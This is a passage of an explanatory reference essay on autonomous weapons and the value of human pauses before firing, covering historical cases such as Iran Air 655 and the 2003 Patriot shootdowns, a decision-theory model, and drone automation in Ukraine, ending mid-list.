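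For *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, Chambers (2003) interviewed Frank Brennan, an officer who had escorted Marshall to the front in Korea in 1953. Brennan thought the group interviews were an effective way to reconstruct a fight. He remembered the question of firing coming up, but said Marshall didn't press it and took only brief notes. Chambers concludes that Marshall's one-quarter figure was probably a guess.

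The battle that Marshall studied most closely suggests the opposite. On Makin Island in the Pacific in 1943, an American engineer ran along the shore shouting that there were 150 Japanese in the trees. Men began firing at bushes and treetops, and kept firing despite orders to stop, even after the engineer admitted he had seen no enemy. The story, retold in American Heritage, comes from an official history based on Marshall's manuscript.

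In *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, Engen (2011) looked for the same reluctance in Canadian wartime records. Canadian officers who answered questionnaires about infantry fire typically complained that there was too much of it. British and Canadian specialists studied the use of weapons in more than 100 rifle companies in north-west Europe and apparently noticed no widespread failure to fire. The army trained its men to hold fire until the enemy was close, because an early shot gave away their position, so not firing could be a sign of discipline.

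Engen acknowledges that some American wartime reports, independent of Marshall, treated failure to fire as a problem. But even accurate figures would not prove an inborn resistance to killing. Marshall's interviews covered one action per company, so they couldn't show whether the same men failed to fire every time, or whether those men had anything to shoot at.

A better-documented failing is that inexperienced soldiers shoot before they can see a target, as an American survey of the period found. This supports Arkin's case for patient machines and weakens the case for weapons that never hesitate. Belief in Marshall's number has also put people at risk. In Vietnam in 1971, according to American Heritage, a new American lieutenant jumped up during an ambush and emptied his rifle while the experienced South Vietnamese troops around him took cover. He had learned in training that only a quarter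 of soldiers fire and that he should set an example.

Complaints about restraint today are more often about rules than about soldiers' reluctance to shoot. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wants "maximum lethality" and has scorned "stupid rules of engagement". Marshall's figures, even if correct, would not support him, because soldiers who follow a rule may be willing to shoot. Hegseth would have to show that the rules cause more deaths than they prevent.

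### Noticing what no rule foresaw

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recalls in *Army of None* (2018) that a small girl in Afghanistan walked in a long loop around his sniper team with her goats. The team later realised that she had been reporting its position to fighters by radio. In Scharre's reading of the law of war, the soldiers could have shot her because she was taking part in the fighting, but none of them considered it.

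He argues from this that no set of rules can cover every situation in war, and that soldiers can fall back on what they know about people when the rules don't help. A machine that followed the law exactly would have killed the girl. Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* quotes Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross making the same point about changes after a machine starts its search, such as a fighter surrendering or being wounded, or civilians walking into the area.

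An engineer can program a weapon never to fire at children, even where the law allows it, and an army can restrict the weapon to objects such as tanks. Either step would have protected the girl Scharre describes, so her story is weaker evidence against all autonomous weapons than it first seems. But the engineer has to think of each exception beforehand, and the machine has to recognise it. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives a harder case, in which a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. People often get such cases wrong too, but they can use the time of day, the behaviour of the neighbours or a mother's shout from a doorway without anyone having listed these as evidence.

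Ramos's own experience complicates his case. In August 2009 he was leading a Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, and had been in a firefight for twenty hours. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

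Human judgment failed even though Ramos had the authority to wait. Everything he heard supported firing, so he had little reason to hold back, and a machine with the same information might well have fired too. Ramos thinks that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions could have changed the outcome, and he wants it to inform the decision without making it. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is less to misread. His story is only one case, but it supports giving commanders a second opinion more than it supports relying on their judgment alone.

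### Refusing to fire

During Egypt's 2011 uprising, the army made clear that it would not fire on the protesters, and President Hosni Mubarak fell. Roth argues that killer robots, lacking such qualms, might have kept him in power. A ruler who needs thousands of soldiers to put down a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. If machines can do the job, the ruler needs only the few people who operate them, which makes repression easier.

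The same argument applies in war. When an order is unlawful or mistaken, someone has to be able to make what one of Ludwig's (2026) interviewees called "the decision not to do a thing". The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false.

However, people often don't refuse. Egyptian security forces killed hundreds of protesters in Cairo in August 2013, only two years after the army had held back. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, American soldiers had time to hesitate, but they killed hundreds of unarmed villagers over several hours. American marines killed civilians at Haditha in Iraq in 2005. Experts told the Los Angeles Times in *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* that the 2006 survey's findings raised concern about more such incidents. In that survey, 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines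 did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

The strongest argument against treating human judgment as a safeguard in itself is that a pause gives people a chance to refuse but doesn't ensure that they will. At My Lai, a machine with a firm rule against shooting unarmed people might have done better than most of the soldiers there.

The reply leaves open who would write the rule. The officers who ordered an attack like My Lai could also have set the machine to treat everyone in the village as an enemy, and every unit would have applied that rule. Some of the soldiers at My Lai disagreed with what was happening. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and got the villagers out. The 17 per cent in the Iraq survey who would have treated every noncombatant as an insurgent were dangerous,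 but they served alongside a majority who didn't share that view. If a program used the same definition of the enemy, every machine running it would apply that definition.

Engineers could try to build machines that can refuse orders, as Arkin attempted with his governor. Arkin acknowledges that armed forces may be reluctant to give robots a right to refuse. A government planning to shoot protesters would be even more reluctant, and could remove the constraint or buy a machine without it. Machine refusal might therefore help a lawful army avoid crimes, but it would do little to stop a ruler who controls the software.

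### Dignity

Unlike the arguments so far, which better machines could weaken or strengthen, the argument from dignity does not depend on what happens on the battlefield. Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, and the philosopher Peter Asaro argue that a decision to kill requires human deliberation. On this view, anyone who takes a life must first consider whether there is good enough reason to end it, which a machine cannot do because it has no grasp of what a death is. An autonomous weapon would therefore wrong the people it kills even if they were all lawful targets. UN Secretary-General António Guterres appeals to a similar idea when he calls killing by machines without human control "morally repugnant", as quoted in Common Dreams' *AI 'Must Be Governed,' Says UN Chief, Sounding Alarm Over Killer Robots*.

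Critics reply that victims of war have never received this kind of attention. A gunner who shells a line of trees doesn't know who is under them, and no one considers the particular person who steps on a landmine. Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, says in the same Common Dreams article that the choice is between smart weapons and dumb ones. A defender of dignity can answer that somebody at least decided to shell those trees at that moment, but somebody also decides to launch an autonomous weapon into a particular area. The disagreement is then about how closely a person must have considered the attack, which no one has specified precisely.

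Requiring human deliberation for the sake of dignity may also lead to more deaths. Suppose soldiers would kill ten civilians in an operation and machines would kill five. Someone who insists on soldiers has to explain why human deliberation is worth five more lives. In the policy paper *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, the philosopher Vincent Müller surveys the moral concerns and concludes that governments should regulate such weapons rather than ban them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, defend the weapons on grounds of fairness rather than simply the number of lives saved. They think some of these weapons could distribute the risks of war fairly.

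In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow grants that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than most critics have admitted, but he argues that using such weapons disrespects the people they target. These views are compatible because treating people with disrespect is wrong even when it saves lives, much as mutilating a dead enemy is wrong although it harms nobody further. Testing the weapon cannot settle whether this wrong is serious enough to outweigh five deaths, because that is a moral judgment.

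If the dignity argument is right, it also applies to attacks that a person approves. An officer who approves a machine's proposal after four seconds has hardly deliberated about the life the strike would end, so someone who objects to autonomous weapons for this reason should object to that strike as well.

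## Calculating when waiting is worth its cost

An officer watching a suspicious vehicle can fire now, hold fire, or take time to check before deciding. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, gives a way to compare these options. The model below is an illustration created for this reference, with invented numbers. It shows which facts and values the decision depends on, but not what an officer should do.

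### Firing or holding on the evidence at hand

Suppose a vehicle is approaching a town. It is either civilian or hostile, and a hostile vehicle will attack unless someone stops it. Let p be the chance that it is hostile, W the harm from striking a civilian vehicle, and M the harm from failing to stop an attacker. W and M can be in any unit, as long as both use the same one. A correct decision counts as zero harm.

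Firing is a mistake only if the vehicle is civilian, so its average cost is (1 − p) × W. Holding fire is a mistake only if the vehicle is hostile, so its average cost is p × M. Firing is therefore better when

(1 − p) × W < p × M, which rearranges to p > W / (W + M).

If p = 0.7, W = 10 and M = 5, the threshold is 10/15, or about 0.67. The expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 from firing now and 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 from holding. Without further evidence, the officer should fire, though the margin is small.

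*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) uses the same threshold in a model of people and software sorting radar contacts into hostile and non-hostile. In legal scholarship, *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) proposes a similar comparison, weighing the value of an attack's desired effect against the harm from a misidentification, each multiplied by its probability. Schmitt and Schauss also ask whether destroying the target would achieve the effect, which the simple model assumes. If a second vehicle were following the first, so that destroying one had only an even chance of preventing the attack, the threshold would rise from 0.67 to 0.8.

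### What a check is worth

Now suppose the officer can wait for a second drone to look at the vehicle. This check is right 90 per cent of the time, for hostile and civilian vehicles alike, and the officer will act on the result. Let d be the chance that a hostile vehicle attacks during the wait.

A civilian vehicle has a one in ten chance of failing the check, which adds 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.3 to the expected loss. A hostile vehicle may attack before the check finishes, or the check may miss it. Together these two risks add 0.7 × 5 × (d + 0.1 × (1 − d)), or 0.35 + 3.15d. The total expected loss is 0.65 + 3.15d.

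The table compares the options when p is 0.7 and M is 5, first with W at 10 and then with W at 50.

| | W = 10 | W = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for firing without a check | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Cost of firing now | 3.0 | 15.0 |
| Cost of holding fire | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Cost of waiting for the check | 0.65 + 3.15d | 1.85 + 3.15d |
| Waiting pays until d reaches about | 0.75 | 0.52 |

With W at 10, the officer should wait even if an attacker is more likely than not to strike first. With W at 50, the officer should hold fire if there is no check, and waiting for one is worthwhile only until d reaches about 0.52. Giving more weight to the harm of striking civilians weakens the case for waiting because the officer would already hold fire without the check. The check can then help only by identifying an attacker in time to stop it, and each false alarm does more harm.

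A check is most useful when the evidence is doubtful. If W is 10 and d is 0.2, the expected loss at p = 0.7 is about 1.3 for waiting and 3.0 for firing at once. At p = 0.99, it is about 1.4 for waiting and 0.1 for firing at once.

Kaza and colleagues use this idea to decide which cases software should pass to a person. For each object, they subtract the expected penalty for a human decision from the expected penalty for the machine's decision, and refer the objects with the largest difference. In a test on a simulated radar screen, using data from 14 participants, this method led to lower penalties than referring objects at random. However, the experiment counted only wrong labels and included no penalty for an attack during the wait, so it is evidence about which cases to check rather than how long to wait.

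The law can require a check even when p is above the threshold. According to Schmitt and Schauss, an attacker who is certain enough to treat a target as lawful must still use feasible means to resolve any doubt that is more than speculative. What is feasible depends on military circumstances, including the time available.

### A pause needs new evidence

In this model, a pause helps only if it can bring evidence that could change the decision. If the second drone only relays the picture the officer has already seen, waiting and then firing costs 3.0 + 3.5d, which is never less than the cost of firing at once. Pausing for a reviewer who sees only the machine's data may likewise bring no benefit.

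The independence of two judgments is partly an empirical question. Kaza and colleagues assume that a person and a machine make unrelated errors even when they examine the same picture, because they pick out different features. This may overstate their independence, since fog or camouflage can mislead both.

*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) sets out the possible combinations of errors for a weapon that fires only if both the operator and the machine judge a target unprotected. Suppose each judgment is wrong one time in ten. If the errors are unrelated, the weapon strikes one in 100 protected objects and fails to fire at 19 in 100 real targets. If the operator and the machine always make the same errors, it strikes ten in 100 protected objects, as many as the machine would alone.

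In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) measure how much the person contributes. Their score is the share of uncertainty about the final action that remains when the machine's output is known. An operator who fires at every flagged target and nothing else scores 0, even with full authority to refuse. They find that the score is often low even when people have major roles, and conclude that a general policy of keeping humans in the loop is misleading. But the score measures influence rather than the quality of decisions, so an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 1.

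### Choosing the weights

W and M are moral choices that someone has to make, and no sensor can measure them. Raising W from 10 to 50 changed the best immediate action from firing to holding, even though the evidence about the vehicle stayed the same.

An engineer who chooses a threshold also sets the ratio of these weights, even without discussing them. If a program fires whenever the chance that an object is hostile exceeds 0.7, that threshold implies that striking a civilian is about 2.3 times (0.7 / 0.3) as bad as failing to stop an attacker.

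In their radar experiment, Kaza and colleagues assigned a weight of 8 to the error of labelling a harmless object hostile and 12 to the error of labelling a hostile object harmless. These weights give a probability threshold of 0.4 for the "hostile" label, so it can be the best label even when the object is probably harmless. That may be sensible for an alert that prompts someone to look again, but it would be a dangerous rule for opening fire. The experimenters didn't tell the participants the weights. Douer and Meyer point out that designers and operators may value outcomes differently, so an officer may be using a system with a threshold they would reject.

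### How much time there is

Horvitz and Rutledge (2013), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, studied the same trade-off in emergency medicine. Their experimental program, Protos, compared the expected benefit of more analysis with the harm from delaying treatment. It measured that harm in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death, and stopped analyzing when the benefit no longer justified the delay. In one example, Protos had to decide whether to recommend ventilation, which was dangerous, for a patient who might have a severe breathing problem. It stopped after 20 seconds when delay made treatment much less effective and after 40 seconds when delay mattered less. It recommended against ventilation in both cases.

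The threshold for acting can also change during the wait. As a treatment becomes less useful, a doctor needs to be more confident that the patient has the disease. Likewise, destroying a rocket launcher prevents less harm once it has fired most of its rockets. If M falls from 5 to 2 while W stays at 10, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.83, and a p of 0.7 no longer justifies firing.

The officer must also decide when to stop checking. If an attack during the wait is very unlikely, a positive result from the second drone raises p from 0.7 to about 0.95. With W at 10, another equally reliable check would be pointless, because even a negative result would only lower p to 0.7, and the officer should still fire. With W at 50, the same negative result would put p below the threshold of 0.91, so the extra check could prevent a wrongful strike.

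Some pauses cause little delay because other work can continue. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) is not about weapons, but it models software agents that may need an answer from a person. Suppose the person has an even chance of becoming available in each period. On average, an agent with nothing else to do waits two periods, while one with three periods of other work finishes a quarter of a period late. A commander can likewise ask for a second opinion while an aircraft is on its way to the target.

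In other cases, more information may not be available before someone has to act, as *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (2013) notes. Air defence against missiles is the extreme case, with d close to 1.

### Rare targets and false alarms

The value of p in this calculation depends on both the system's accuracy and the base rate. Suppose a system examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 20, or 2 per cent, are hostile. It detects 95 per cent of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 19 hostile vehicles and 49 others, so only 28 per cent of the 68 flagged vehicles are hostile.

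If 200 of the 1,000 vehicles were hostile, the same system would produce 190 correct flags and 40 false ones, so 83 per cent of its flags would be right. An army that tested it where targets were common could therefore badly overestimate how often its flags would be right in a city full of civilian traffic.

*Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2018) gives an example of a sensor that reports Russian bombers with 80 per cent confidence, once over Kiev and once over New York. An operator who considered the location might correct the first figure to 90 per cent and the second to 0.01 per cent.

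With 20 attackers among the 1,000 vehicles, W at 10 and M at 5, firing at every flagged vehicle would hit 49 civilian vehicles and miss one attacker, for a total penalty of 495. Never firing would give a penalty of 100. If the second drone checked every flagged vehicle and no attacker struck in the meantime, the penalty would fall to about 64. About 22 vehicles would fail the check, and 78 per cent of them would be hostile, which is enough to justify firing when W is 10 but not when it is 50.

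### What the model leaves out

The officer may not know p. Horvitz and Rutledge show that someone who must act immediately should use the average of the probabilities they consider possible, so an officer who thinks 0.5 and 0.9 are equally likely should act as if p were 0.7. This works only if the estimates are not systematically wrong. The Air Force's experimental program showed 90 per cent confidence but was right only about 25 per cent of the time. With W at 10, an officer who believed the 90 per cent figure would expect an average loss of 1.0 from firing. The actual average loss would be 7.5, compared with 1.25 for holding fire.

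Armed forces can also greatly underestimate the harm they cause. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. As Just Security recounts, they found that one in five strikes had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Some victims were near a legitimate target, but many deaths appeared to result from flawed or outdated intelligence.

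If software mistakes one type of farm vehicle for a launcher, it may repeat the mistake wherever that vehicle appears, and a check that is right 90 per cent of the time on average may miss that error every time. People also become less accurate when they have too much to check. Participants in the radar experiment needed about 12 seconds to assess each object properly, so they could assess only about ten in a two-minute round.

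An enemy can also exploit the rule. If an army always waits 30 seconds, attackers will try to strike within 25. Schmitt and Schauss note that some armed groups deliberately fight near civilians and blend in with them. This makes checks less reliable, and an accuracy rate measured before the enemy adapted may no longer apply.

A more basic objection is that the calculation can permit killing someone who is probably a civilian. If M were 50 and W were 10, the threshold would be 0.17, so the calculation would let an officer fire at a person with an 80 per cent chance of being a civilian. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, argues that this ignores the moral difference between killing and letting die. In Haque's view, soldiers must hold their fire unless they reasonably believe the person is a combatant, and how much more certainty they need depends on the stakes. *Deontological Distinction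 in War* (2019) accepts a minimum but sets it at the point where the evidence makes the person more likely than not to be a combatant. It argues that giving extra weight to the difference between killing and letting die above that point counts that difference twice.

Either minimum would rule out firing at a vehicle with a 28 per cent chance of being hostile, however large M was. Schmitt and Schauss would accept more doubt for a more valuable target, which they think reflects the law better than Haque's approach. But they reject attacks based on speculation, find no numerical standard in the law, and warn against using their formulas mechanically.

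Some people object to assigning numerical values to lives. When diplomats negotiated the modern rule of proportionality in the 1970s, some complained that it compared values with no common measure. An officer who refuses to assign numbers must still fire or hold, and either choice implies a limit on the ratio of W to M, beyond which the other choice would do less harm. That ratio describes the choice but does not justify it. Someone who believes that soldiers may never fire at a probable civilian rejects the comparison itself, since a large enough M would outweigh even a very large W.

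## Weapons that fire without waiting for a person

Some defences against missiles have had an automatic mode for decades, because a ship or base under attack may not have time to wait for a person's order. The simplest is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy began fitting to its ships in 1980. Its radar searches for approaching objects, and its computer works out from their speed and course whether one is likely to hit the ship. In automatic mode, the gun then fires without an order. The radar tracks both the target and the gun's shells so that the computer can correct the aim.

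Aegis, which controls the longer-range missiles on American cruisers and destroyers, gives the crew more choices. Scharre explains in *Army of None* that the crew writes rules in advance for objects of a certain speed, height, direction or distance, and decides how much of the response to automate. In most settings a person must still act before Aegis launches a missile. In the most automatic setting, Auto-Special, it fires at anything that fits the rule unless someone stops it. Patriot, the US Army's lorry-mounted defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles, has a similar pair of modes. An operator must order each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode Patriot fires unless the operator stops it.

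### Seconds of warning

Suppose a missile flies towards a ship just above the waves at 300 metres a second, slightly slower than sound. Because the earth is curved, a radar on the ship's mast may not detect it until it is about 25 kilometres away, 83 seconds before it hits. A gun with a range of 1.5 kilometres can hit it only in the last five seconds. If the missile is three times as fast, the crew have 28 seconds, and the missile is within the gun's range for less than two. A person might manage to approve one shot in that time, but probably not six shots at six missiles from different directions.

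Crews have died because their ships did not fire in time. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, apparently by mistake, and killed 37 American sailors. The Stark carried a Phalanx, but the crew had left it on standby. Afterwards the United States revised its rules of engagement to stress that commanders did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

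States have accepted automatic fire mainly under narrow conditions. The weapon protects one ship or base, so it fires only at things that come near. The crew can switch the automatic mode on when they expect an attack and off when friendly aircraft are nearby. The usual target is a missile or shell, which carries no people and looks like few harmless objects in flight. An operator can also stop the weapon, but if five seconds is too little time to approve a shot, it is usually too little to recognise a mistake and cancel one.

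Even under these conditions the weapons make mistakes. During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to mislead an incoming missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the cloud, hitting the Missouri with four rounds. Nobody died, partly because there was little else in the line of fire, but the danger is much greater where airliners fly.

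### What happened to Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis combat system, and people often cite the case in arguments about automated weapons. The fullest account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the report of a Navy inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Fogarty's team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which recorded the aircraft's movements and the buttons the operators pressed.

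The Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. The ship's radar detected the plane 47 nautical miles away. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" before anyone had assessed it, because standing orders required that label for aircraft coming from Iran. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, later said he would have those orders corrected.

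Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. The Airbus answered in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use. About three minutes into the flight, the ship's identification supervisor saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The inquiry concluded that the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor had selected the airliner on his screen as it left the runway, but his equipment did not follow it. For almost 90 seconds, the equipment remained set to pick up replies from the airfield's distance, and atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a signal from there to the ship.

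He announced a possible F-14. The Mode II reply did not show up in the ship's main data, but the label remained. He had also checked the civil flight timetable, which didn't help because the airliner was 27 minutes late. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

As the aircraft came closer, another member of the crew began reporting that it was descending towards the ship. He repeated this whenever the internal radio circuit was free, and towards the end he was shouting. The aircraft was climbing the whole time. The console in front of Rogers's main air-defence adviser showed the correct altitude, but he did not look at it. He later said he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screens he used could not show altitude.

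The table compares the tapes for the last minute or so before launch with what the crew reported at the time or remembered later.

| | Ship's data | Crew's reports and memories |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Between about 11,000 and 13,000 feet, climbing | Descending; several people remembered about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Increasing; two people remembered 445 and 450 knots |
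| Position | Inside the 20-mile-wide civil airway, 3.4 miles from its centre | Away from the usual line and moving into an attack position |

An air controller in the crew remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet when it was six miles away. The inquiry found that the aircraft passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, which explains the figure.

Some later writers blame a change of track number, the label operators use to call up an aircraft's data. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number another ship was using for it. Soon afterwards, 4474 appeared in the shared data as a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. The inquiry ruled out two aircraft having the same number at the same time, but someone could still have looked up the old number by mistake. The tapes show that one operator did so for five seconds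 and got a speed of 448 knots, close to what two colleagues remembered. The match may be a coincidence, and it would not explain the false reports of descent.

The ship broadcast repeated warnings on military and international distress frequencies. The airliner's crew were busy with the climb and air traffic control, and the inquiry thought they were probably not listening to the distress channel. Snopes notes that the Vincennes did not try the air traffic control frequencies, where a civil pilot was most likely to respond. Some of the military warnings were addressed to an "Iranian fighter", so a pilot who heard one might not have realised it was meant for him.

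### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

The Navy's report does not support the common account that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew overruled it. Aegis correctly measured the aircraft's position, speed and whether it was climbing, and it recorded the right transponder code. These readings fitted an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify types of aircraft. Its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. People entered the labels in the system, first "assumed enemy" and then "F-14".

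The crew launched the missiles manually, not through an automatic mode. Rogers turned the firing key, and several operators struggled to complete the further steps required. One asked for a guidance radar more than 20 times while a colleague who had to authorise it kept pressing buttons that didn't complete the process.

The crew relied on each other and neglected accurate data from their command system, so it is also hard to argue that they trusted the machine too much. Fogarty's report says that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the information from that system. Navy medical experts suggested that the crew had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort what they see to match that expectation.

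Rogers had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited more than a minute longer, partly because it was not emitting radar signals that would mark it as a fighter. During that time he received more false reports. He could have checked an altitude reading in a few seconds and learned something his colleagues had not told him. The crew of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles to the east, had much of the same information. Two of them judged the aircraft to be a civil flight, and their captain decided it was no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. His decision was easier, since the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gunfight.

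Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered and could have attacked from its true height. Both supported Rogers's decision given what he had been told, and Fogarty found no negligence. A copy of the US Department of Defense report includes the defence secretary's instruction to withdraw the one administrative censure that Crist had reported. The American military was judging itself, so its conclusions about blame carry less weight than the data tapes, which contradicted the crew's reports.

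They also contradicted Crowe. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he first told the public the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour.

Whether an automatic system would have spared the airliner depends on its firing rule. A system allowed to fire only at descending aircraft would have spared it, but one set to fire at any "assumed enemy" that came within 20 miles would have launched before Rogers did. Crowe recommended better displays, including an indication on the large screen of whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. This would have given the crew better information without lengthening their pause.

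### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The British board of inquiry found that Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The misidentification began in the software, which classified objects by how they flew. Its criteria were broad enough to cover many different missiles from around the world, and a jet descending towards an airfield could also meet them.

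The label meant that the supposed missile might be heading for the battery, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer, probably because of a fault that the pilots had no way of noticing. The battery also lacked the codes for another transponder mode, and its main communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. Each of these problems deprived the crew of evidence that might have contradicted the software.

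According to the board, the crew's training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It had covered generic threats, but not the particular threats in Iraq or how to spot a false alarm. The board also concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A short wait would probably have saved two lives even if the crew had thought of nothing new, whereas on the Vincennes waiting mostly led to repetitions of the same mistake. However, if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the crew could have died by waiting.

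Scharre recounts that American forces tried to add a human step by keeping Patriot launchers on standby, so that a battery could not fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April a battery's screen showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battery from its headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready in case the track proved real. But the battery was in automatic fire mode, so this step, which was meant only as preparation, launched two missiles. They hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

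The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report published in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach suited the heavy missile attacks the Army had prepared for. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The board recommended giving operators a larger role, supported by new software, displays and training. The British inquiry recommended changing the classification criteria and the firing rules, and giving pilots better warnings when their transponders fail.

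John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since its early years, led a study of the human side of the accidents. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that people are bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always right. They have little to do for long periods and then must spot a rare error within seconds. Adding an approval button doesn't solve this if the operator lacks the skill to question what the screen shows. Hawley wanted crews to train on ambiguous and misleading situations rather than rehearse standard drills, and he doubted that the Army had done this thoroughly enough. Part of the problem is automation bias, which researchers have also measured in experiments. But the soldiers who shot down the Tornado were also following their training, so telling them to be more sceptical would not have been enough.

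### Why jamming moves the choice onto the drone

Air defences became automatic because missiles left so little time to react. In Ukraine, one of the main reasons for automating drones is that they lose the radio link to their pilots. The pilot of an ordinary attack drone watches its video and sends back steering commands. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise on the same frequencies. Jamming often works best near the target, where the drone is close to the jammer and far from its pilot, so the video may fail just as the pilot is about to aim.

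A fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind the drone avoids jamming, though it limits where the drone can fly. Another solution is software that takes over for the last part of the attack. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software finds the same patch of the image in each new frame and steers towards it. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone can continue. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026) describes Ukrainian units using drones of this general kind, which resist jamming and complete the final stage of an attack themselves.

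This works only if the pilot finds a target before the link fails. If jamming covers the whole area, the pilot may never see one. An army can then give up the attack, send the drone to fixed coordinates, or let onboard software search for a target.

A program that follows a target chosen by a person doesn't have to identify what the target is, though it can lose a lorry behind smoke or switch to a similar vehicle beside it. A program that picks its own targets has to compare everything in view with the kinds of object in its training data. It can mistake a school bus for a troop carrier, and the rarer real targets are, the larger the share of its choices that will be wrong. Nobody can call off either attack once the link to the operator is lost. But if the program is only following, a person looked at that particular vehicle and chose it a few seconds earlier, whereas if it picks the target,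 the last human judgment may have been about a type of object in an area the operator had not seen that day.

Press accounts often blur this difference. Outlook India points out that resistance to jamming does not make a drone an autonomous weapon, because it may navigate alone to a target that a person has chosen. Russia's V2U drone compares its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, according to International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Ukrainian intelligence thinks this reduces the drone's need for satellite navigation, which Ukraine jams heavily. The small computer that compares the images can also run software for choosing targets, so finding it in the wreckage does not by itself show whether it was used to choose one.

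Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that three Ukrainian drones flew to a Russian position and decided among themselves when to strike. Although the drones reportedly chose when to attack, a person may have chosen the position.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

A drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, apparently without reaching its target. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone crashed into a wall while steering towards a petrol station. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, was running away when it exploded. The other two victims were Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. The first official reports listed two dead and nine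 injured.

Ukrainian specialists believe that people sent the drone to the station and that its software was meant to choose what to hit there. Their evidence varies in strength:

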